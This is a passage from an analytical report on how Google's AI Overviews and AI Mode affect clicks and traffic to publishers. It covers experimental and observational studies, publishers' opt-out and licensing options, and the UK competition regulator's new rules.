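| Effect on outside clicks | −38% | −39.8% |
| Effect on zero-click searches | +33% | +34.5% |

*The click figures cover only searches that triggered an overview.*

An outside click is a click on an unpaid link to another website from anywhere on the page. This includes citations in the overview, so the loss already accounts for the visits they bring. In an article about the revised results, Agarwal and Sen put those visits at only about 8% of all clicks.

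The two groups should have behaved the same way on searches that did not trigger an overview, and they roughly did. In April, people who saw Google as usual made 0.63 outside clicks per search and the other group made 0.66, a gap that could easily be chance. People clicked on advertisements 0.02 times per search with or without the overview.

More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change to Google or were unsure. In a survey at the end, the two groups gave almost identical scores, all around 4 out of 5, for satisfaction, information quality and ease of finding information. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take visits from publishers without measurably improving search. However, the survey asked about Google Search in general, and a person could save ten seconds on half their searches without giving Google a higher score.

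The percentages are easy to misread because they depend on the starting point. The same difference of 0.23 clicks is a 38% fall from 0.61 or a 60% rise from 0.38. A headline about how much traffic publishers would regain without overviews can therefore use a much bigger percentage than one about how much they have lost.

The experiment did not cover phones, and people who take surveys for money may search differently from others. It also had fewer participants than the roughly 1,500 planned in its registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026).

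### The loss per 1,000 searches

The 38% applies only to searches with an overview. The next table uses the April figures to calculate the effect across 1,000 searches of all kinds, assuming that overviews affect only the searches where they appear.

| | Searches | Outside clicks with overviews | Outside clicks without overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview triggered | 420 | 160 | 256 |
| No overview triggered | 580 | 365 | 365 |
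| All searches | 1,000 | 525 | 621 |

Publishers as a group lose about 96 visits per 1,000 searches, or 15%. Comparing all searches in the two groups directly gives a larger fall, from 0.64 to 0.52 clicks per search, or 19%, but that includes a difference between the groups that arose by chance in searches without an overview.

The result is similar when counted per person. Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, those who saw Google as usual made about 51 outside clicks each, about 15% fewer than the average of about 60 for those without overviews.

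The 15% loss would grow if Google showed overviews on more searches. If 60% of searches triggered one and the rates in the table stayed the same, the loss would be about 138 visits per 1,000 searches.

Google says that people are searching more. The number of searches would have to rise by about 18% to make up for a 15% loss of clicks per search, and the experiment can't completely rule out a rise that large. People who saw overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks, roughly 5 more than people who didn't, but the margin of error runs from 12 fewer to 22 more. The drop in clicks from searches that triggered an overview is much clearer, from about 24 per person to 16, and those totals already include clicks from any extra searching.

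### Who loses the clicks?

Nearly all of the loss came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. People made 0.32 outside clicks per search when an overview appeared there, compared with 0.60 without it. For overviews lower down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. Moving overviews down might not restore the visits, because Google chose the positions and may put overviews lower for searches where people were going to click anyway.

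The first organic result lost the most clicks. It received 0.12 clicks per search with an overview above it, compared with 0.23 without one. A publisher in first place therefore has more to lose than one in seventh place, which few people clicked on before.

The June version also sorts searches by purpose. Informational searches, in which people want to find something out, made up 71% of the total and lost 0.26 clicks each. The researchers found no clear effect on searches for a particular website or a purchase, but these samples were smaller. A site that explains how mortgages work is probably losing a larger share of its visits than a bank whose customers search for its name.

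The effect was larger for people over 37 and for people comfortable with AI tools. It did not differ clearly by gender or race.

### Why the AI Mode results are only suggestive

According to the June version, people who stayed in the AI Mode group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, about a third fewer than the 0.53 made by people who saw Google as usual. The 0.53 figure already includes the effect of AI Overviews.

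But many people left, either by removing the extension or by installing a second one to get ordinary results back. Those who stayed probably liked AI Mode more, and may have been more willing to accept its answers without clicking. Because people could choose to leave, random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable.

The two click rates also measure different things. The researchers counted each AI Mode conversation, which can contain several questions, as one search with all its clicks. This makes AI Mode look better for publishers than it is. But participants had to use AI Mode even to find a website by name, which few people would choose to do. They rated their satisfaction more than a point lower than the other groups did.

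### How wrong were the simple comparisons?

The US-based Pew Research Center followed about 900 adults through almost 70,000 Google searches in March 2025. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, people clicked an ordinary link on 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without. They ended their session on 26% of searches with a summary and 16% of those without. Google objected to the study's method and choice of queries.

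Agarwal and Sen's data show how far such a comparison can go wrong. Suppose they had no second group and only compared searches with and without an overview among people who saw Google as usual. In April, they would have found 0.38 clicks with an overview and 0.63 without, a fall of 40%, close to the true effect of 38%. But they would have found a 44% rise in zero-click searches, when the true rise was 33%. Without the experiment, nobody could have known that selection distorted the click figure only slightly and the zero-click figure more.

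Companies that sell search optimization services have published higher estimates. Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* compares 150,000 keywords that had an overview with 150,000 informational keywords that didn't, using data from December 2025. The 58% is the drop in clicks for the first-ranked page only. That page lost about 48% in the experiment, so the two results are closer than the headlines suggest.

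Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* points out that neither Pew's study nor Ahrefs's earlier one separated AI Overviews from older features such as featured snippets. Those features also affect where people click, so they could push the estimates up or down.

Changes over time are even harder to interpret. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery* reports data from the marketing company Seer Interactive on click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times Google showed the link. On searches with an overview, the rate rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026. People may have started clicking more, but Google may also have started showing overviews on different searches.

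Some evidence from earlier in 2025 supports the second explanation. UCLA Anderson Review cites an analysis of more than 10 million keywords in which searches for a particular website grew from under 1% of searches with an overview in January to about 10% in October. People making such searches usually click through regardless of what else Google puts on the page, so including more of these searches raises the average click rate even if each overview has the same effect as before.

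Seer's data also show a click-through rate of 2.1% for pages that the overview cites, 0.9% for pages it doesn't cite, and 3.3% when there is no overview. Google presumably cites pages that suit the question better, so the data don't show that a citation doubles a page's visits.

### What happened to Wikipedia?

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used Wikipedia's many languages to deal with the problem of other changes. AI Overviews reached American searchers before most of the world had them. If overviews reduced visits, the English version of an article should have lost more visits from search than the German or French version of the same article. The basic calculation is:

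Effect = (English visits after ÷ English visits before) ÷ (German visits after ÷ German visits before) − 1

Suppose an English article falls from 1,000 visits a month to 900, while the German one falls from 200 to 190. The English article kept 90% of its visits and the German one 95%. The estimated effect of overviews is 0.90/0.95 − 1, or about −5%. The German figure is an estimate of the share of visits the English article would have kept without overviews, given other changes such as declining interest in the subject.

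The researchers made each comparison with a statistical model of about 500,000 articles, giving more weight to popular ones. Visits from search to English Wikipedia fell by 5.45% relative to the German edition and 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million fewer visits a month.

An earlier version of the paper put the fall at about 15%, and the October 2026 version replaces that figure. A separate comparison with Japanese still gives 16.5%, but it covers only the first few months, and the researchers treat it as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size. These large differences show that the estimate depends heavily on the comparison used.

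Even the 5% estimate needs some caution, because the method assumes that visits in the two languages would otherwise have moved in parallel. When the researchers relaxed this assumption, the result held only if any later drift between English and German was no more than 40% of the largest change between them before the launch. The limit for French was 35%. English speakers could also have taken up ChatGPT faster than German speakers, which would produce the same pattern in the data.

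A fall of 5% is consistent with the experiment's 40%, because most of the visits in the Wikipedia data did not involve an overview. Many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States, and Google showed overviews on only some searches. As an invented example, if Americans made 40% of the visits and 30% of their searches had an overview, only 12% of visits would have been exposed to overviews. A fall of 5.1% in total visits would then mean a fall of about 43% in the exposed visits.

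AI answers may not reduce traffic to every site. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, found that AI Overviews increased engagement in Reddit communities, although more engagement doesn't necessarily mean more visits from Google. Engagement may have risen because people go to Reddit for other people's experiences and opinions, which are harder to replace with a summary than a definition is. The finding also fits Google's statement that visits are shifting towards forums and videos.

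### Zero-click rates and publishers' traffic

According to UCLA Anderson Review, the research company SparkToro used Similarweb's data and found that as many as 68% of Google searches in the United States in the first four months of 2026 were "zero-click", meaning they ended without a visit to a website. AI did not cause all of these. In the experiment, 60% of searches by people who saw Google as usual were zero-click, compared with 50% among people who never saw an overview. Overviews therefore accounted for about a sixth of the zero-click searches in the first group.

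According to Similarweb estimates for the news industry, reported by Search Engine Roundtable in 2025, the share of searches without a click rose from 56% to 69% after AI Overviews launched. Visits to news sites from search fell from a peak of more than 2.3 billion in mid-2024 to less than 1.7 billion. The peak came a few months before an American presidential election, so visits might have fallen afterwards anyway.

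Small publishers seem to have lost the most search traffic. Over two years, visits from search fell by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium ones and 22% for large ones, according to Search Engine Journal, citing data from Chartbeat, which measures audiences for publishers. A survey by Digital Content Next, a trade association, found a much smaller median fall of 10% from a year earlier, as Xu and colleagues note. The survey covered only established publishers, over eight weeks in mid-2025.

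These series don't show why publishers' traffic changed, and chatbots are one rival explanation. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Padilla, Lam and colleagues that followed 2,041 Americans who started using ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Google's Bard in the tools' first year. Their searching hardly changed for about five months, then fell, eventually by 21.7%. Searches with question words fell sharply, while searches for a website's name held steady.

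The effect on websites was uneven, much as in the Chartbeat data. The researchers ranked sites by size and split them into four groups with equal total traffic. The group with the smallest sites contained about 4.5 million of them, and its traffic from these users fell by 41.8%. The 500 largest sites had no significant loss. This happened before AI Overviews existed, so by 2025 small publishers may have been losing visits for two reasons.

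### Publishers' own figures

DMG Media, which owns MailOnline and Metro, told the UK's competition regulator that its click-through rate had fallen by 89%, according to DIGIT. The company was asking the regulator to act against Google, so it had an incentive to present its worst case. The figure may be right for the searches the company chose, but it can't be typical. If overviews usually had that effect, people in the experiment would have made about 0.07 outside clicks per search with an overview, not 0.38.

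Business Insider's visits from organic search fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. Google launched AI Overviews about two years into that period, so they can't explain the whole fall. At *The New York Times*, search supplied 36.5% of traffic in April 2025, down from almost 44% three years earlier, but search's share can fall just because visits from other sources grow.

The losses may still be serious for the companies concerned. A publisher deciding how many journalists to employ needs to know how many visitors it has lost, whatever the reason, but the reason matters to a regulator deciding what to require of Google.

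### Are the remaining clicks worth more?

Google's main reply is that the lost visits were not worth much. In August 2025, Reid said Google was sending "slightly more quality clicks" than a year before, meaning clicks after which people don't quickly return to the results. On this view, overviews remove visits from people who wanted one fact, and the people who still click want to read more. Search Engine Journal reports that Reid later repeated the argument on Bloomberg, again without supporting data.

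The experiment can test this. In the June figures, for every 100 searches that triggered an overview, people made 37 outside clicks when they saw it and 62 when they didn't. Suppose all 25 missing clicks were quick returns, along with 7 of the remaining 37. Quick returns would then make up 19% of clicks with overviews and 52% without them, a difference that would be easy to detect.

Agarwal and Sen found that people who clicked through to a page behaved about the same with and without overviews. Visitors were about as likely to return to the results with the back button, about as likely to leave within ten seconds without doing anything on the page, and stayed about as long. The visits that publishers lost therefore seem to have been similar to the ones they kept.

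Time on a page is difficult to measure accurately, and the researchers did not record purchases or subscriptions, so a clothing shop might still find that its remaining visitors buy more. Reid's statement was also about Google as a whole. Better ranking or a different mix of queries could raise the average quality of clicks even if overviews did nothing to improve it.

Google's claim that total clicks were "relatively stable" has a similar weakness. Search Engine Roundtable noted that Google gave no figures and compared against a year that already had AI Overviews. A comparison with 2023 would be more useful.

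### What can Google's new click data test?

*New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the reports that Google added to Search Console in December 2026. They show clicks, impressions (the number of times a link appeared in an AI feature) and click-through rate. To protect privacy, Google groups similar queries instead of listing each one.

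Google announced that half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI features get a higher click-through rate there than from Search overall. A hobby blog and a national newspaper each count as one site in that figure, so it does not show what happens to most clicks. Early checks by outsiders were less favourable. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, looked at ten sites. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, saw lower rates in AI features on most of the sites he checked, but neither his sample nor Southern's represents the web.

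A later analysis shows how easily these rates can mislead. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages*, reports that AI features had a lower rate than regular results across whole sites but a higher one on the same pages, for every type of page except homepages. Both can be true, as this invented site shows:

| | Regular results | AI features |
|---|---|---|
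| Homepage | 300 clicks from 1,000 impressions (30%) | 20 clicks from 100 impressions (20%) |
| Guides | 20 clicks from 1,000 impressions (2%) | 57 clicks from 1,900 impressions (3%) |
| Whole site | 320 clicks from 2,000 impressions (16%) | 77 clicks from 2,000 impressions (4%) |

People who search for a site by name click on its homepage, and most of those searches involve no AI feature. These clicks raise the site's overall click rate for regular search results. For the site's guides alone, the AI feature has the higher click rate.

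Google's way of counting impressions also makes click rates confusing. If an overview links to two pages from one site, Google counts one impression for the site and one for each page, according to its *Generative AI performance report (Search)*. One click would then give a rate of 100% for the site and an average of 50% for the pages.

A higher rate in AI features would not prove that they help publishers, either. Fewer people click on a regular link when an overview sits above it, which lowers the rate that Google uses for comparison. The overview could therefore have the higher rate while reducing the site's total visits.

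Publishers can use the new data to see how many visits the AI features send them, which pages get those visits, and whether clicks rise as fast as impressions. On the sites that Wilson-Beales checked, impressions in AI features rose between two periods, while the click-through rate fell on most sites. The number of visits may also be unclear, because an AI Overview can contain a box of news headlines, and Google does not say whether a click on one of them counts as a click from an AI feature.

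The data can't settle the dispute over quality because they don't show what visitors do after clicking. They also leave out the visits that an overview prevented. Some publishers may try to estimate these lost visits by opting out of AI features and watching how their traffic changes. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that did this and saw a possible rise in clicks on its regular listings. But after a site opts out, Google can still write an overview from other pages and show it above the site's link.

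Measuring the full loss requires removing the whole overview for a random group of people, as Agarwal and Sen did for 374 people. Google could run the same experiment on millions, on phones as well as computers and in every country, and publish the difference in clicks for large and small sites.

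## How can publishers respond, and who will produce new information?

Publishers can keep their work out of generated answers in several ways, but they can't stop the answers from appearing. If one recipe site refuses, Google can use another and still show a generated answer above everyone's links. Refusing therefore achieves less when many other sites could supply the same material.

### What each choice does

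| Choice | What it stops | What it costs | Who can best afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in | Nothing | Visits from people who stop at the answer | Sites whose visitors still need to click, such as shops |
| Refuse Google-Extended | Training of Gemini and use as a source in the Gemini app | Links from Gemini | Most sites, if ordinary search works as Google says |
| Restrict snippets | Use of the text in AI Overviews | The description under the ordinary link | Sites that people search for by name |
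| Opt out of AI search features | Use and links in AI Overviews and AI Mode | All visits from those features | Sites with material that nobody else has |
| Leave Google Search | Any appearance in its results | All visits from Google Search | Sites with a large direct audience |
| Sell a licence | Nothing, unless the contract limits use | Negotiation, and dependence on the buyer | Mostly large publishers |

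Google-Extended is a name that a site can list in its robots.txt file, not a separate crawler. Google still fetches the site's pages with its usual crawlers if the site refuses Google-Extended. According to Google's help page *Search generative AI control*, refusing it limits the training of the models behind AI Overviews. But those models can still retrieve the site's pages when someone searches, so a newspaper that refuses Google-Extended can still be a source for an AI Overview.

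A publisher can keep a page's text out of AI Overviews by adding a nosnippet tag. But the tag also removes the snippet under the page's ordinary search link, as Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (2026) explains, so people have less reason to click.

In 2026, Google gave website owners a way to opt out of AI-generated answers without affecting their ordinary snippets. They can apply the setting in Search Console to a whole site or to one section, such as example.com/recipes/. Google then stops using those pages to write answers in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover, its feed of suggested articles, and stops linking to them there. Google began testing the opt-out with British sites in June and launched it worldwide in August. Changes take effect within days, so a publisher can try the setting and reverse it.

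Google promises in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* not to use a site's choice to leave overviews as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search. Agarwal and Sen point out that leaving could still indirectly lower a site's ordinary ranking over time, if appearing in overviews helps that ranking.

News sites have another reason to hesitate before opting out, because Google sometimes places its Top Stories box inside an AI Overview. NewzDash, a company that tracks news in search results, looked at trending searches with a Top Stories box and found the box inside an AI Overview in 15.5% of American searches and 17.5% of British ones. Its founder expects sites that opt out to lose those places too. Search Engine Journal notes that Google has not confirmed this and that NewzDash did not publish its sample sizes.

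The opt-out also covers only the publisher's own site. If another site carries a copy of an article, as Yahoo News did with the *USA Today* article in the Tow Center's test, Google can presumably still use that copy.

A publisher can leave Google Search completely by adding a noindex tag to its pages. A writer with thousands of paying newsletter subscribers might manage without Google, but *The New York Times*, which got more than a third of its traffic from search in April 2025, would find it much harder.

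In Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use*, Stuart Forrest, a former executive at the magazine publisher Bauer Media, says the right to opt out is almost unusable in practice. One of his complaints was that publishers lacked the data to judge what they would lose. Google partly addressed this in December by adding AI clicks to Search Console.

### Does refusing Gemini reduce links in AI Overviews?

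Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers that Gemini never cited, including *The New York Times*, CNN, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*. Organic results and AI Overviews each linked to every one of them for at least 20 queries. Gemini also never cited Facebook, Yelp or the film database IMDb. All these sites blocked Google-Extended, so Google seems to respect that setting in Gemini.

AI Overviews were less likely than organic results to link to sites that blocked Google-Extended, even though that setting should not affect overviews. The researchers compared links for the same queries and accounted for each site's popularity and type.

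Google might apply the setting more widely than it says. But a simple rule against these sites would not fit the results for searches about politicians, where overviews cited *The New York Times* more often than organic results did.

Sites that block Google-Extended may differ from other sites in ways the researchers did not account for. A publisher wary of AI might also restrict its snippets or put its articles behind a paywall, and either could make its pages harder to use in an answer.

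How the researchers assembled their data could also explain part of the gap. They included every page that organic results, overviews or Gemini had cited. Suppose that, for one group of sites, organic results link to 10 pages and overviews to 8, with 3 pages in both. Of the 15 different pages, overviews cite 2 fewer than organic results do, a gap of 13 percentage points. If Gemini cites 5 other pages from those sites, the total rises to 20 and the gap shrinks to 10 points. Gemini can't add pages from sites that refuse Google-Extended, so those sites would seem to do worse in overviews even if overviews treated all sites alike.

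The audit shows only an association at one point in time. Because robots.txt allows different rules for different folders, a publisher could test for a cause by disallowing Google-Extended for a random half of its archive folders. It could then compare how often overviews link to each half over the next few months. This test would miss any penalty Google applied to the whole site, but it would be better evidence than comparing *The New York Times* with a publisher that made a different choice.

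Grossman and colleagues suggest that publishers may need to reconsider blocking. Their data give only weak reason to expect that stopping would bring more links in AI Overviews, although allowing Google-Extended at least makes a publisher eligible for links in Gemini.

### Why one site's refusal achieves little

Suppose two recipe sites are the only good sources for 1,000 searches, and they split the clicks equally. When Google shows a generated answer, people click ordinary links 350 times and citations 30 times. Without a generated answer, they click 610 times. These totals roughly match the field experiment by Agarwal and Sen.

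| | Site B stays in | Site B opts out |
|---|---|---|
| Site A stays in | A gets 190, B gets 190 | A gets 205, B gets 175 |
| Site A opts out | A gets 175, B gets 205 | A gets 305, B gets 305 |

If A opts out alone, it loses its 15 citation clicks to B, and the answer stays at the top of the page. If both sites opt out, Google has nothing to write an answer from, and each site gets 305 clicks. Neither would then want to opt back in, because a site that did so alone would get only 205. But getting both to opt out at the same time is difficult.

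With ten sites, an agreement to leave would also be hard to keep. Each site gets 38 clicks if they all stay and 61 if they all leave. But if nine leave, the one that stays gets 65 (its 35 ordinary clicks plus all 30 citation clicks), so each site has an incentive to stay while the others leave. With these numbers, that incentive exists when there are nine or more sites, and many common questions have far more than nine good sources.

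The example assumes that Google cannot answer without the sites. In practice, the model may know enough from its training to write something anyway.

A publisher has more power when its material has no substitute. If only one laboratory has tested a new washing machine, Google cannot get the results elsewhere. That advantage may not last, because Google can use other sites' articles once they report the results. On its help page, Google warns sites considering the opt-out that content from other sites may appear similar to theirs.

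Cohen and Davies (2026) make a related argument about competition in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews*. They argue that AI Overviews do harm mainly by keeping traffic that would otherwise go to publishers, and that letting each publisher opt out does little about this because the overview remains.

### What happened when one site opted out

Cyrus Shepard, who writes about search optimization, removed one site from Google's AI features for 28 days. The site had been appearing in them 500 to 1,000 times a day, about 10% of its impressions in Search. Shepard (2026) reports in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* that these appearances stopped within an hour and returned almost as quickly after the test.

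Search Console did not yet count AI clicks separately, so Shepard estimated them from the change in total clicks. The estimate was 0.9 clicks per 100 AI impressions (plausible range 0.7 to 1.1), compared with about 0.4 per 100 impressions for the site overall. At that rate, AI features supplied about 21% of the site's clicks from Google, the figure in Southern's headline.

The site's ordinary links also did slightly worse during the test. The possible lift that Southern mentions came while the site was in the AI features, not after it left them. Shepard estimates this effect at about 2.3% and suggests that people are more likely to click a site when they see it twice on a page.

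But the published figures imply that the site got only about 20 to 40 clicks a day from Google. A 2.3% effect would be roughly half a click a day, and chance could easily produce a difference that small over four weeks. The site also changed during the test. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate*, reports Shepard's comment that new posts and searches for the site's name had raised its average position.

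The 21% is an estimate of what this site loses by leaving AI Overviews while overviews written from other sites stay on the page. It doesn't show that the overviews increased the site's traffic. Shepard had also worked to win AI citations, so a typical site might lose less.

A larger site could run a more reliable test by using the opt-out in randomly chosen weeks over several months. Search Console now counts the AI clicks directly, so the test would mainly need to estimate the effect on ordinary links.

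### Selling access

Google has two programmes that pay publishers or license their work. About 400 publishers, including *The Washington Post*, CNN, Axios and the *Financial Times*, take part in its News AI licensing pilot, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). How the pilot compensates them is still unclear.

The other programme pays publishers according to how much their content contributes to answers in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. Schwartz (2026), in *Google tests paying publishers for using its content*, describes it as a Search Console feature named "AI contribution". The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reports that it has about 100 participants.

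Google's payments to publishers are small, at about 0.1% of the publishers' advertising revenue, according to a figure from The Information cited in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026). One publisher earned more than $1 million in a year and another received roughly $50,000 to $60,000, according to *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (Slashdot, 2026). At 0.1%, the larger payment would imply more than $1 billion in advertising revenue. Few websites earn that much, so the percentage probably varies a lot.

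Suppose a publisher gets a third of its visits from Google and its advertising income is proportional to its total visits. If AI Overviews reduce the visits from Google by 15%, the publisher loses about 5% of its advertising income. A payment equal to 0.1% of its advertising income would replace one-fiftieth of the loss.

Publishers also have trouble checking whether Google has paid them fairly. Participants told reporters that payments were uneven and hard to track from month to month (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*). Publishers couldn't check the amounts from citations alone, because citations don't reliably show which pages an answer used.

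Other AI companies have signed larger deals, mostly with large publishers. In May 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's agreement with the paper's owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. In 2025, the *Journal* reported that Amazon would pay *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. Both companies bought rights to use articles in AI products, so the prices do not show what a citation in a search answer is worth.

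Smaller publishers rarely have enough material to interest a buyer, or lawyers to negotiate with one. Pay-per-crawl schemes are meant to avoid the negotiation. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, began testing one in July 2025. Each site sets a price per page request. When an AI crawler requests a page, Cloudflare returns the price and sends the text only if the crawler's operator agrees to pay.

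Charging crawlers for access gives small sites a way to earn money, but only companies that want a page and identify their crawlers will pay. The price also has little connection to how much a company uses the page, since a system could fetch it once and use it in one answer or a million. The scheme gives publishers little power over Google because Google uses the same crawler for ordinary search and AI Overviews. A site that demanded payment from that crawler could lose its place in both.

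Agarwal and Sen argue that none of these payments replaces the chance that a visitor will subscribe, join a mailing list or remember the publication's name. The payments could also leave publishers dependent on Google for income as well as visitors. Agarwal and Sen suggest this might be why Reddit and similar sites have hesitated to renew their licensing deals with Google.

### Will publishers produce less?

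Generated answers could, over time, reduce the supply of original work they depend on. With fewer visits, publishers would earn less and pay for less original work, and later answers would have poorer material to draw on.

The first step has the strongest evidence, because the field experiment measured the fall in visits directly, but it did not measure income. Xu and colleagues found that at least 50.6% of the pages cited in the overviews they collected carried display advertising, so their publishers normally earn something from a visit. The amount per visit is unknown. About half of the searches in the sample were about sport, so the share of pages with advertising could be quite different for medical or legal questions.

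A modest fall in income can have a large effect on a business with high fixed costs. Suppose a publisher earns $1 million a year from advertising and spends $950,000. A 5% fall in income would eliminate its entire $50,000 profit. The publisher would then have to find other income or cut spending, and original reporting costs more than rewriting what others have published.

Some publishers say this is already happening. Xu and colleagues cite the music site Stereogum, which attributed a 70% loss of advertising revenue to AI Overviews, and the travel blog The Planet D, which closed after its traffic fell by 90%. Cohen and Davies point to mass layoffs of journalists, citing among other examples the publisher of the *Daily Mirror*, which put 600 jobs at risk in September 2025 because of AI and changes in reader habits.

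The losses in these cases are serious, but it is unclear how much AI Overviews contributed to them. The Planet D's 90% fall in traffic is much larger than the experiment's results would suggest, even for a site that always ranked first. AI Overviews may have hurt it more than an average site, but changes in its ranking or in demand for travel advice could also have reduced its traffic. Newspapers were already cutting jobs long before AI Overviews launched in 2024.

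Some publishers are trying to depend less on search by building subscriptions, newsletters and social media audiences. This may work well for a specialist publication with loyal readers. It is harder for a site whose visitors come with one question, such as how to remove a wine stain, and never return. Even subscription businesses need new readers, and some of those readers first find them through search.

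Grossman and colleagues expect generated answers to help niche sites at the expense of established publishers, because AI Overviews and Gemini cite less popular domains more often than organic results do. These citations could support new specialist work if they brought enough readers or payments, but the evidence so far is about links rather than income. In Chartbeat's data, small publishers had the largest falls in search traffic, although those figures do not isolate the effect of AI Overviews.

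Google disputes the premise. Nick Fox, a senior vice president, told the BBC that "from our point of view, the web is thriving". A growing number of pages would not prove this, because pages that repeat existing information are easy to produce, especially with AI. A better measure would be the number of articles with new interviews, documents, tests or observations.

The last step, in which less original work leads to worse answers, has the least evidence. Gemini hints at what could happen, since many well-known publishers have already withdrawn their pages from it. In searches about politicians, Gemini relied more than ordinary Google Search did on Fandom, a collection of fan-written encyclopedias, and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. It also cited more sources rated questionable. The publishers' withdrawals may have contributed to this, but Gemini could also choose sources differently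 for other reasons.

A publisher that refuses access still produces articles that people can read and other reporters can follow up, even if Gemini does not use them. But if a local newspaper closes and nobody attends the council meeting, there may be no article for anyone to find. An audit of citations would not detect that loss, because it covers only pages that exist. Researchers would have to count original reports on the same towns or subjects over several years and check whether the number fell most where publishers had lost the most visits to generated answers.

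## What have regulators and courts required?

The UK has the most detailed rules on generated answers. Since 3 December 2026, Google has had to credit the pages it uses in these answers and let sites keep their pages out of them. The European Union has ruled against Google on ranking and ordered it to share search data, and is still investigating Google's use of publishers' content. In the United States, a federal judge has dismissed three antitrust suits over that use.

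### Consent

In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, gave Google "strategic market status" in general search. A company with this status has to follow rules that the CMA writes for it, even if nobody has shown that it broke competition law. The CMA imposed its first rule on 3 June 2026. *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) sets out the CMA's reasons, and *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* contains the binding text.

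Google must let any site keep pages crawled for ordinary search out of Google's generative AI. A site can refuse to let its pages be used for grounding or training, including fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular task. The refusal applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode, as well as products outside Search, such as the Gemini app. Google may not punish a site for refusing, for example by ranking it lower. Google also may not get around a refusal, for example by paying another company to crawl the site.

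The right doesn't require Google to remove pages already used to train a model, and Google may still use withheld pages that appear in open-source datasets. Publishers objected that some of these datasets may not be legal. The CMA replied that its rule concerns what Google gains from its own crawling, and that anyone can use an open dataset.

Most of the duties took effect after six months, but Google has nine months, until 3 March 2027, to let publishers withhold individual pages from grounding in Search. A newspaper could then keep one investigation out of AI Overviews while leaving its restaurant listings in.

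Google opposed control over single pages. It said this would require crawling the same pages repeatedly, confuse users, and not fix systematic errors in its answers. The CMA saw no evidence that more crawling would be necessary and noted that Google already offers page-level controls for other purposes. Google later accepted that it could build the control in nine months.

The dispute over fine-tuning went much the same way. Google warned that withholding pages from fine-tuning could hurt publishers, because some of the same models help judge which pages are relevant in ordinary search. Publishers feared that Google would use fine-tuning to get around their refusal to allow grounding. The CMA sided with the publishers, and Google then said it did not expect to need an extra control.

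Many publishers asked for separate choices, so that a site could allow training but refuse grounding, or appear in AI Overviews but not AI Mode. Google said a site would be free-riding if it stayed in the answers to keep its visits but refused the training that makes those answers possible. The CMA decided that more choices within Search were unnecessary and would add complexity.

Many publishers also wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. Sites could then block the AI crawler themselves and check their own logs to see which pages each crawler had fetched. The CMA thought this would work about as well as better controls but cost more. Google's main crawler already accounts for about half of all web crawling, so a second one of similar size would slightly raise costs for a very large number of sites. Publishers would also still have to trust Google, which could pass pages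 from one system to another internally.

### Payment

The UK rule does not require Google to pay publishers. Some publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews are too prominent on the results page for them to realistically opt out, so the regulator should speed up its work on fair terms. The CMA answered that the right to refuse would improve their bargaining position. It will watch whether more deals follow and bring forward further measures "if needed".

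Cohen and Davies, whose case against opt-outs the previous section described, asked the CMA for a mandatory licensing scheme instead. They pointed to EU copyright law, which already lets news publishers refuse the use of their work or charge for it, but argued that Google's bargaining power has undermined that right. Publishers who sued Google in the United States alleged that it had blocked news in Spain, Australia, Canada and California when lawmakers there tried to make it negotiate payments. If Google can credibly threaten to stop carrying news, publishers have little power to charge for it.

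The CMA has thin evidence on the size of the benefits, which it judged "potentially very large" but difficult to state with precision. Google complained that the calculation overstated how much of news sites' traffic comes from Google. The CMA did not investigate further because it thought the benefits it had left out were larger than any such error. This evidence may be enough to justify a fairly cheap rule, especially as Google was already building an opt-out, but it is a poor basis for predicting what publishers will earn.

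### Credit and information

Google must take reasonable steps to attribute pages clearly and accurately in its AI features and give readers a clear way to reach them. Google said the duty was unnecessary because it already had good reason to credit sources, and that the duty could reduce clicks for publishers.

An early draft of the CMA's guidance referred to pages that make a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that significance is hard to determine and that the wording might force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA dropped the phrase, so the final rule doesn't specify how much a page must contribute before Google has to credit it.

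A publisher who suspects uncredited use has no special complaints procedure. The CMA rejected one as too burdensome, given the number of sites in Google's index. Google says people can already report bad answers with a thumbs-down button, but a publisher can't see what Google does with those reports.

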